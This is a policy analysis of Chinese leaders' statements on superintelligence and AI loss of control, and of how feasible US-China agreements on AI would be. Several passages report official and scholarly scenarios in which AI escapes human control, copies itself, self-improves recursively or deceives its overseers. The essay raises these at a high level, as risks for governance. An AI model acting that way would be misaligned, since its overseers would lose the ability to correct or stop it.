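# The Chinese Communist Party's stance on superintelligence and the feasibility of US-China negotiation on AI development

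## What would the two countries be negotiating about, and who speaks for China?

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments see the technology as a source of economic and military strength. In September 2026, during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither step requires anyone to build less powerful AI or to build it more slowly.

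Some AI researchers want governments to go much further and agree on limits before people lose control of a system they have built. Whether Beijing would consider such limits depends partly on what the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party believe about AI that surpasses human ability. Outsiders have to infer those beliefs from a small number of public texts, most of them written in stiff official prose that translators render in different ways.

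### Words that mislead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The difference matters to diplomats because a government that expects superintelligence may also expect that whichever country builds it first will gain a decisive lead. If both governments think so, each speeds up for fear that the other will get there first. This is an AI race in the strict sense, which is more than ordinary commercial rivalry.

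US officials have blurred the meaning of "superintelligence". On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the word already had a meaning and that nobody could tell whether Trump had it in mind. Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026), announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The administration's term covers both spam filters and future systems that exceed human ability, so an agreement about SI could leave out superintelligence.

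The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which English-language reports usually translate as AGI, is ambiguous. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the research organisation GovAI, listed two other translations, "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It also cited a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, which describes a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" but does not require it to match or surpass people. The translation affects how official statements are understood. When the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, used the term in 2023, *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, by Jiang and Feng, reported that China's leaders were worried about AGI. If the term is translated as "general-purpose artificial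 intelligence", the leaders were talking about broadly capable systems like ChatGPT, which were already on the market.

Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) prefer "general purpose", because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. They explain this choice in a note to *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025), an interview with a prominent AI scientist at Peking University. But in that interview, Zhu says he wants a system that can complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions from its own values, which is closer to AGI. The meaning therefore varies with the speaker, and official texts are often too short to settle it. China's five-year plan of March 2026 has only half a sentence on the subject, which calls for exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A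 post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, presented this as a commitment to AGI, and a commenter objected to the translation. Specialists also disagree about the underlying aim. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* presents AGI as a top Party priority.

A third ambiguous word is *kekong* (可控), "controllable", which appears throughout Chinese AI policy. An English reader may take it as a promise to prevent loss of control (*shikong*, 失控), the situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Sometimes it does mean that. But in Xinhua's official account of a Politburo meeting on AI, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi asked both for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable and for an "autonomously controllable" base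 of chips and software. The editor of DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the meeting, interpreted the second use as freedom from troublesome foreign dependence. In rules on what chatbots may tell the public, control can also mean political control. A US negotiator who hears "controllable" may therefore assume agreement about runaway AI when the speaker means reducing dependence on foreign chips, such as Nvidia's.

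### How the Party-state arrives at a position

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggests that anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI should first specify what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". Qian's example in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* is "Way to AGI", an online guide that has drawn more than two million visitors. Qian found two documents that discuss AGI as a concept among the guide's hundreds. Most of the others teach people to build and sell simple AI products. Popular enthusiasm for the term "AGI" is therefore very weak evidence of what China's leadership wants.

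Xi leads the Party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, as general secretary of the Party and president. Below him are the Politburo, a group of twenty-odd senior officials, and its smaller Standing Committee. These leaders set a general line, which the State Council, China's cabinet, turns into plans and regulations for ministries to carry out. The foreign ministry speaks to other governments and at the United Nations. The commerce ministry handles trade negotiations and China's own export controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services that the public can use.

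These bodies have different interests, so it matters which one is responsible for the AI talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the AI talks before the September summit took place within consultations on economic and trade issues. This arrangement means that senior negotiators discuss AI, and that they discuss it alongside tariffs.

Politburo study sessions offer one of the few views of the top of this structure. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes them as two-hour meetings on a subject the general secretary considers a priority. They happen roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, the members discuss, and Xi gives a speech, which Xinhua summarises. The April 2025 session was the second on AI, after one in October 2018. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina collection, stressed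 that Xi uses such occasions to signal preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The summary is therefore closer to an instruction than a record of the members' views, and officials seeking promotion will quote it for years.

### Which statements count as evidence

Foreign journalists have often quoted whichever Chinese voice was quickest. In 2016 *The Guardian* reported that "state media" wanted China to plan to take Taiwan by force, on the strength of an editorial in the *Global Times*, a mass-market tabloid. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) offers a corrective, which draws on Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, and Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment. Miller's rule is that a comment has as much authority as its issuer has rank in the hierarchy. With the addition of the sources that matter for AI, the order is roughly this:

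| Source | Authority | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi; decisions of the Politburo and Central Committee | Highest | The line that officials must follow |
| Laws, State Council plans, statements by ministries and regulators | High within the issuer's field | What the government intends, or wants other governments to hear |
| *People's Daily* editorials | High, since the paper stands for the Central Committee | The Party's public argument |
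| *People's Daily* commentaries under the pen name "Zhong Sheng" | Middling | A message, often for foreign readers |
| Think tanks, scientists and company heads speaking for themselves | Low | Advice that may reach the leadership; the bounds of permitted debate |
| *Global Times* | Lowest | Domestic pressure that the authorities allow |

The lower half of the table is less settled than the upper. Swaine first treated Zhong Sheng articles as "quasi-authoritative" but later moved them down to the better class of unauthoritative sources. Their intended audience is another reason for caution. The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* found that the 2025 articles cited American economic history and American critics of tariffs, apparently to sway debate in the United States. The *Global Times* finances itself and chases readers, but the propaganda system directs it and has used it to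 send deliberately vague signals, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*. A belligerent editorial there may reflect policy or a bid for readers, and a foreign reader usually cannot tell which. Among experts, a researcher at an institute that drafts standards for a ministry deserves more attention than a professor who appears regularly on television.

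Xi's statement to the Politburo at the April 2025 session is authoritative. He said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, noted in the DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders had not described AI risks as "unprecedented" before. Zhu, by contrast, was giving a scientist's opinion in the Yuan interview when claiming that the contest over general AI is a struggle for control of the narrative, in which Americans exaggerate the importance of computing power. That opinion favoured Zhu's own line of research over the large language models on which most Chinese companies were working. It could easily be misreported as China's position because Zhu belongs to a national political advisory body and gave the interview to a state-run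 outlet.

Even an authoritative statement is weak evidence of intent if the speaker loses nothing by making it. Xi lost nothing by calling the risks unprecedented, and in the same speech he urged the country to win superiority in AI. Scholars of international relations therefore look for "costly signals", which are statements or acts that would hurt a government that did not mean them. The harm can be immediate, as when a regulator holds back a profitable product, or it can come later, as when a leader makes a specific public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Such promises are weaker signals in China than in a democracy because no opposition or free press will punish Xi for a reversal, though reversing himself in front of foreign governments would still do him some harm. The best evidence is a high-ranking text that officials then enforce at some loss to themselves.

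Track 1 talks between the two countries bring together governments, while Track 2 talks bring together scholars or former officials, who can speak freely because they can't commit their governments to anything. Track 2 talks may still shape policy. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in the DigiChina collection that Xi's description of AI as a public good for humanity came directly from the Venice Statement, which Chinese and Western scientists issued in 2024 after one such dialogue. That inference is shaky because Xi had already promised in 2020 to make Chinese vaccines a "global public good", so the phrase could have come from either the statement or his own earlier language.

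### A ladder of possible agreements

"Negotiation on AI" can mean anything from a yearly meeting to a treaty that caps computing power. The possibilities can be ranked by how much they require of each side. Any of them is feasible if both governments prefer it to no agreement, can make their own agencies and companies comply, and would notice if the other side broke it.

Dialogue, the least demanding option, is easily feasible because leaders can order officials to attend and any absence would be obvious. But the governments' preferences limit even dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

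An incident channel would require more. Both sides would benefit if, for example, an AI agent escaped its operators' control and attacked a foreign power grid, and a prompt warning kept the victim from mistaking the attack for an act of war. Washington proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would also depend on companies reporting incidents to their governments quickly and on someone in each capital being authorized to pick up the phone. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because a government that received no warning could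 not tell from the silence alone whether the other side had withheld one or had nothing to report.

The next rung is the exchange of testing methods, which laboratories use to check whether a model can help make a biological weapon, break into computers or evade its overseers. Each country is safer if the other tests well. But a good test may reveal what a country's own models can do, and a method for drawing out a dangerous ability may help someone develop it. Either side could secretly hold back its best methods, but the loss would be small, so the exchange can work despite a good deal of distrust.

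Shared prohibitions rule out particular uses or behaviour, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Governments can agree on such bans when neither wants what is being banned, and can enforce them most easily where the military is the only user. A ban that covers the public is harder to enforce if developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because no government can recall the copies. It is also nearly impossible for one country to check a promise about what happens inside another's military command system.

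Development limits, at the top, are agreed restrictions on how capable AI systems may become, how fast they may advance, or how much computing power may be used to develop them. These would bind the most valuable companies in both countries, and a side that cheated might gain a great deal. Such limits therefore depend mostly on verification, meaning ways for each side to check the other's compliance. How good verification must be depends on what the governments believe about superintelligence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government values mutual restraint at 6, an open race at 2, and racing alone while its rival holds back at 10. If the rival catches cheating with probability *q*, and then both return to racing, cheating is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average. Restraint is worth more only if *q* is above one half.

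If the same government suspects that it would lose control of whatever it built, racing alone might be worth only 7 to it, and the required *q* would fall to one fifth. If fear pushes that value below 6, the government has no wish to cheat and needs only to be confident that its rival thinks likewise. A leadership that sees superintelligence mainly as a prize would need intrusive inspection before it could trust a limit, but one that sees it mainly as a danger could accept much less. The calculation assumes that detection comes early enough for the honest side to catch up. If the cheat has already built a superintelligent system by then, even a high *q* does not protect the honest side.

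## What have Chinese leaders said about superintelligence and losing control of AI?

No member of the Politburo Standing Committee has publicly spoken about superintelligence in the strong sense or backed a halt to its development. China's leaders talk instead about control. Between 2023 and 2026, increasingly senior sources raised the idea that people might lose control of AI, beginning with an ambassador's metaphor, followed by a regulator's technical framework and then a speech by Xi Jinping. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a short memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of these statements and argues that Beijing wants to coordinate on the problem. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

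### Wild horses and gray rhinos

On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world had to regulate AI to keep it from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and that humanity needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He wanted a way to stop a system that gets out of control, but did not suggest that anyone stop building more capable ones. In the same passage he asked governments to make sure that machines never kill on their own, so he probably had weapons in mind at least as much as superintelligence.

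Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative three months later. The foreign ministry used its text to support talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times, which Xi repeated almost word for word in 2026. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit, alongside the United States and more than two dozen other governments. The signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and warned of unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The term is more common in Western safety research than in Chinese official writing, and the British hosts drafted the declaration, so China's signature is weaker evidence of its leaders' thinking than their own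 words.

The next notable speaker, Ding Xuexiang, ranked much higher, as a vice-premier and member of the Standing Committee. He addressed the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. He said that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", a stock phrase in Chinese policy for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. No other Standing Committee member has come so close to describing an AI race. But Ding did not say what the countries were competing for or what harm would result. As a remedy, he proposed robust rules under the United Nations.

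Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking leader, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that countries should form a governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". His government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same time. In Chinese usage, "governance" covers spreading AI as well as making it safe. The plan's English text, in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also calls for faster construction of data centres, computing power and clean electricity around the world, and for help to developing countries that want their own AI.

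### "Loss of control" before Xi used the phrase

China's internet regulator was more explicit than the diplomats, who spoke in metaphors. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a September 2024 safety framework written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. A year later, they expanded the framework to include a sudden "leap" in intelligence preceding these events and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. That scenario comes close to superintelligence, but the drafters were technical specialists several levels below the Politburo.

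Xi took longer to use such language. When he called AI's risks "unprecedented" in April 2025, he did not mention loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, says he first expressed alarm at a Politburo study session in January 2026. She noted in DigiChina's forum on his July speech, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that he was discussing future technologies as a whole at that session.

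Also in January, the *People's Daily* printed a conversation about superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"; Peng and Zeng, 2026). Peng Fei, a commentator on the paper's staff, complained that some developed countries had pressed the accelerator to the floor. When Peng asked how to keep blind competition from ending in loss of control, the scientist Zeng Yi replied that it would be better to slow down slightly and build a firm foundation for safety. *China Daily* ran an English version the next month, *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (Zeng and Peng, 2026). An interview carries far less authority than an editorial, but this one shows that the Party's newspaper will let a scientist recommend a slower pace, at least when the countries accused of recklessness are foreign.

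Party theorists were meanwhile publishing a much calmer account. In June 2026, Hongqi Wengao, a sister journal of the Party's main theory magazine, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), a feature with contributions from three scholars. One of them, Yang Jianlei, wrote that AI is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and that people want a technical system that extends their own abilities, not a separate "mind". Yang drew on Marxist theory, which measures a society's productive power by its tools, and classed AI as a new tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own. Yang therefore argued that both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to strategic misjudgement. If Yang is right, losing control of AI could be a disaster, as losing control of a power station could be, but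 it would not involve a rival intelligence.

When the *People's Daily* wrote about the United States that month, it stressed a different danger, the division of the world into rival AI blocs. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the paper called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries, according to Tian (2026), in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*. It accused "some people" in the United States of turning AI into a weapon through investment restrictions, chip export controls and limits on cloud computing. Tian considered the commentary one of Beijing's clearest accounts of AI's place in the relationship. The commentary argued for cooperation mainly on the ground of shared benefit and presented American restrictions as the obstacle.

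### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the opening speech. The government released the full text in Chinese and English, whereas his most substantial earlier remarks on AI were public only in official summaries. The speech is therefore the best single piece of evidence about the leadership's declared view.

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four points, on development, security, culture and international governance. Under security, he said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "always under human control". Most of this had come up at the Politburo session of April 2025. In the same paragraph, he then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's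 usual complaint about American technology controls.

The new phrase came near the end of the speech, when Xi said that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The official English loses a construction in the Chinese that ties each duty to the pace of progress: the faster AI develops, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more precisely they must judge the degree of regulation, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. Xi took rapid progress for granted and called for safeguards to keep pace with it. His concern with the precise "degree" (尺度) of regulation also suggests that he thinks there can be too much of it. He wants China's AI to develop quickly but under human control, and earlier in the speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and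 stability". Zhang Jun had compared it to a runaway horse in 2023.

Xi also asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. Inherent risks arise within the technology, for example when a model is unreliable or behaves in ways its makers did not foresee, while secondary risks, such as fraud or unemployment, come from its use. Arcesati read the distinction as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models. The evidence for this is weak, because the regulator's 2024 framework also used the word "inherent" but put loss of control in a different category, the ethical risks of applying AI. Xi may therefore not have meant a system with goals of its own.

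People who followed the speech through the news may not have learned that Xi mentioned loss of control. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), an English summary from the same day, included his line about human control but left out the one about loss of control. This may simply be because the phrase fell outside the four numbered points. The German broadcaster DW led with Xi's appeal for cooperation and his message that no single country should dominate AI.

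### Whose control, and over what?

Arcesati called the line in Shanghai Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but doubted that China's leaders share the concern with alignment that drives the international safety community. Arcesati based this doubt partly on an essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the Party's top theory journal. Arcesati inferred from the essay that the Party is moving towards a wide definition of human control, which includes preserving human judgement, power and "subjectivity", a Marxist term for people's standing as those who act and decide. The editors of the June feature in *Hongqi Wengao* had also urged readers to hold on to subjectivity.

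The two concerns call for different remedies. If officials, doctors and judges are handing their judgement to machines, a government can require a person to make the final decision. That rule gives little protection against a system that can deceive that person, which is what alignment researchers fear. A Chinese delegation could promise in good faith to keep humans in control and believe it had met the American concern without ever discussing deception.

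Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has given the clearest example of concern about control in the political sense. In April 2026, Chen wrote in *Qiushi* about the "tremendous impact of AI on future warfare and human civilization", in a translation by the consultancy Trivium China (2026). In September, Chen warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. These are worries about unrest at home and attack from abroad. But they could lead a Leninist party to share alignment researchers' fear of losing control of AI, whatever it thinks of Western arguments about extinction, because an AI system that obeys nobody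 would not obey the Party either.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw more change than Arcesati did. Lu observed that Chinese leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of their remarks, and that Xi had now given it a prominent place. Lu explained that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. As Chinese models approach the frontier, China has to deal with the problem itself. Lu also suggested a more self-interested motive, that China needs to show foreign customers and researchers it shares their concerns if it hopes to sell AI to the world and lead its governance. Lu did not say which motive matters more.

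Much of the strongest language appears in texts for Chinese officials, so it probably isn't meant only to improve China's image abroad. Xi warned the Politburo in January, and Lu noted that Xi gave AI safety more substantial attention at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. Xinhua's English summary, which foreign readers were most likely to see, left out the phrase that would have impressed them. This suggests that the leadership wants its own bureaucracy to take the matter seriously, but it doesn't show how much growth or influence Xi would give up for safety.

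Other contributors to the forum expected the speech to have limited practical effects. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted more testing of models before release and stricter rules about what companies may release. In Schaefer's reading, Xi also recommitted China to open-source AI, despite the risk of letting powerful models circulate freely, because their popularity abroad gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought Xi aimed his lines about civilisational diversity at the developing world, not Washington. Xi's announcements support that view, since he promised developing countries 5,000 training places and celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai but offered nothing specific to the United States.

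### How much MIRI's memo proves

MIRI contends that Beijing has been open to international talks on governing AI since 2017 or earlier, and the memo is good evidence for that. For three years, officials from an ambassador up to the general secretary have treated the loss of human control as a legitimate subject and have asked for international rules. These statements count against the view that Beijing would refuse even to discuss the loss of control.

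To support a halt to superintelligence, however, MIRI needs a stronger conclusion, and for that it matters who is speaking. In the October version of the memo, eight of the thirteen entries come from officials, state bodies or agreements that China joined. The other five concern scholars or the safety institute that some of them lead, and Zeng Yi appears in four of these. Every quoted reference to superintelligence, extinction or existential risk comes from the scholars. A reader can easily combine the officials' authority with the scholars' fears and conclude that the Chinese government is afraid of superintelligence, which none of the entries documents.

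In July 2023, Zeng warned the Security Council about human extinction as an expert invited by Britain, which chaired the meeting. Only Zhang Jun, who spoke of the stop button at the same meeting, represented China. The scholars' remarks still have some value as evidence, because the Party sets the limits of public debate and has allowed people with these views to hold official posts, lead institutions and write in its newspaper. Their warnings therefore circulate among people close to the leadership, but this does not show whether the leaders believe them.

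MIRI's memo also selects quotations in a way that makes its case look stronger than it is. It places Xi's warning about loss of control beside his call for "a consensus-based global governance framework", implying that he proposed the framework in response to the warning. In the speech the two are far apart. Xi called for the framework in his fourth point, where he wanted countries to coordinate their development strategies and technical standards so that AI would "better benefit humanity". The memo also quotes his sentence about human control but omits the next one, about overstretching national security. An American negotiator who prepared only from the memo would not be ready for chip controls to come up early in talks.

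In July, MIRI introduced the quotation from Xi with the claim that he had warned that AI "could escape human control". The October version drops this claim, which was an overstatement because Xi asked for precautions without saying how likely the danger was. The update also adds stronger evidence from TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards. In September 2026, TC260 wrote that AI shows a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems. It said that the speed and direction of this process might exceed human control and called for vigilance. This statement comes closer to the concern about superintelligence than any other official entry, but TC260 is a technical body.

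China's willingness to write global AI rules at the United Nations is also poor evidence that it would accept a mutual limit with the United States. Zhang spoke at the UN, and both Ding and the foreign ministry wanted rules under its auspices. China can usually count on the votes of many developing countries there, and Washington has little patience with the institution. The speakers risked little by asking for rules that nobody had yet drafted. The only bilateral item on MIRI's list is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

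### Superintelligence, and whether to stop

Xi did not use the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" in his speech. He came closest when he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and his answer was better governance and wider access. Party writers have since gone further, but their essays carry less authority than his speech.

A week after Shanghai, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI goes out of control?"; Zhong, 2026). Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, noted the researcher Yann LeCun's scepticism, and concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real, but ruled out refusing to develop AI. Instead, Zhong used the risk to argue for China's middle course between Europe, where strict regulation hampers innovation, and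 the United States, which in Zhong's view leaves so much to the market that its AI may go out of control.

The bluntest warning appeared in the print edition of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The term usually means a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, though some Chinese readers take the phrase (智能爆发) more loosely as a burst of intelligence. On either reading, an AI with its own goals no longer fits the doctrine that AI is only a tool. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in so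 authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The same post allows that the passage may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The passage is very short and follows longer ones on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

*Qiushi* does not call for AI development to slow down. Thorbecke (2026) reported in October, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, that Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and suspects that people who want to slow AI want to hold China back. *Qiushi*'s proposals are consistent with that suspicion. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Join hands to build a just and reasonable global AI governance system"), republished on the journal's website on 27 November, proposes safety red lines that nobody may cross,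 but it does not specify where they should lie and favours leaving industry room to experiment. It suggests autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection as subjects for long-term dialogue. Because rival blocs are unlikely to agree on everything soon, it recommends that governments first build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

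## Is the Chinese government racing to build superintelligence?

No published Chinese government plan makes superintelligence a goal, and none sets a budget or deadline for AGI. But several of the country's leading labs openly want to build AGI. The more the state shares their ambition, the more it would give up by accepting a limit on AI development.

### Three readings of the same plans

The Jamestown Foundation, which sees AGI as a top Party priority, argues that Beijing wants both frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy, and that each supports the other. It says widespread use earns money and public support, while breakthroughs would give China a general intelligence under its own control. This account is hard to test because both a robot in a car factory and a research laboratory count as evidence for it.

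The opposing view is that Beijing's strategy is to spread useful AI, and that AGI is at most a research interest. In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the disagreement as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It counted policymakers as believers only if they expected AI to surpass people in essentially all relevant kinds of thinking within years. That standard is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so a government could fail to meet it and still want AGI.

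Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University who often talks with officials at the state planning commission, holds a Chinese version of the Skeptic's view. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compared American developers to Daoists who seek immortality through sudden enlightenment, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps refining a trade. Di suspects that AI may keep approaching the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human abilities, without reaching it. But Di also wants Beijing to subsidise the adoption of Chinese AI abroad, "even at a loss if necessary", to occupy markets before American companies do. On this view, China is competing hard for customers and data rather than for superintelligence.

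It is also possible that neither government believes in superintelligence. The independent researcher Patrick Dugan argues this in a Daily Caller News Foundation opinion piece, *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here's How* (2026). Dugan thinks the White House and the Politburo both regard AI as a dangerous technology, somewhat like nuclear weapons, and not as "the end point of human history". Dugan inferred this from the two governments' general posture and from Leninism's concern with order, and cited no Chinese document. However, Dugan also writes that China's leaders do not desire superintelligence but "fear they need it to compete", which would be an AI race in the strict sense.

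### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo session of 2025

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 set out China's ambition to become a global AI leader by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats the policies of 2025 as a continuation of that plan. Jamestown traces the AGI goal to the plan's phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Chinese phrase does contain the six characters *tongyong rengong zhineng*, although the same Jamestown article later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. The phrase describes a topic for mathematical research and does not refer to human ability. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian (2026) considers it safe to read Beijing's 2017 use of the term as general-purpose AI. Spending on the government's AI "megaproject" was also modest,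 at about $300 million across dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic.

The industry ministry evidently did not take the Politburo's use of the term *tongyong* AI in April 2023 as an order to race to AGI. A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily* explained *tongyong* AI as the opposite of specialised AI, meaning a system that can do several kinds of task. The ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, at a time when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

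Two years later, the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models, as Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in DigiChina's collection. She also took the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, as a sign of a lack of interest in AGI, because his field is computer vision and pattern recognition. Qian draws the opposite conclusion from that choice. Zheng has described AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, and in July 2025 he told the World AI Conference about systems that refine their own behaviour in a continuous loop. The Politburo may therefore have heard about AGI from a scientist whose idea of it differs from Silicon Valley's, but Xinhua did not publish the lecture.

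Jamestown calls the session "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". Its main evidence is Xi's call to 占领先机、赢得优势, which it translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese has no word for "decisive" and means roughly "move early and win the advantage". Jamestown gives a milder translation a few paragraphs later. Adding "decisive" makes an ordinary call to compete sound like a belief that one breakthrough will settle the contest.

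Specialists in the DigiChina collection disagreed about what Xi wanted. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, thought he saw a competition that China could win through adoption. Triolo stressed fear, writing that Chinese leaders increasingly sense that the United States means to reach AGI first, gain a decisive advantage over China and use it. If Triolo is right, American talk of a race could push Beijing into one that its own plans do not require. The official summary included no budget, and Xi's most concrete demand was for home-grown chips and software.

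### What AI Plus measures

The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus plan, has firmer targets. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and society, but the plan gives no percentage for this goal. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, coordinates the work. The State Council promised more fiscal support without naming a sum.

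All of these targets concern the use of AI, and China could meet both percentages with the models of 2025 if enough people and companies adopted them. Jamestown describes the targets as "AGI-linked", although AGI does not appear in the plan. It also paraphrases the State Council as urging companies to adopt "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", whereas CSET translates the passage as referring only to companies whose operational logic is "based on AI".

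The plan does give some support to frontier research, including new model architectures, several competing technical approaches and very large computing clusters. Qian found that state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify work on AGI, so an official text can help AGI research even if it doesn't make AGI an official aim.

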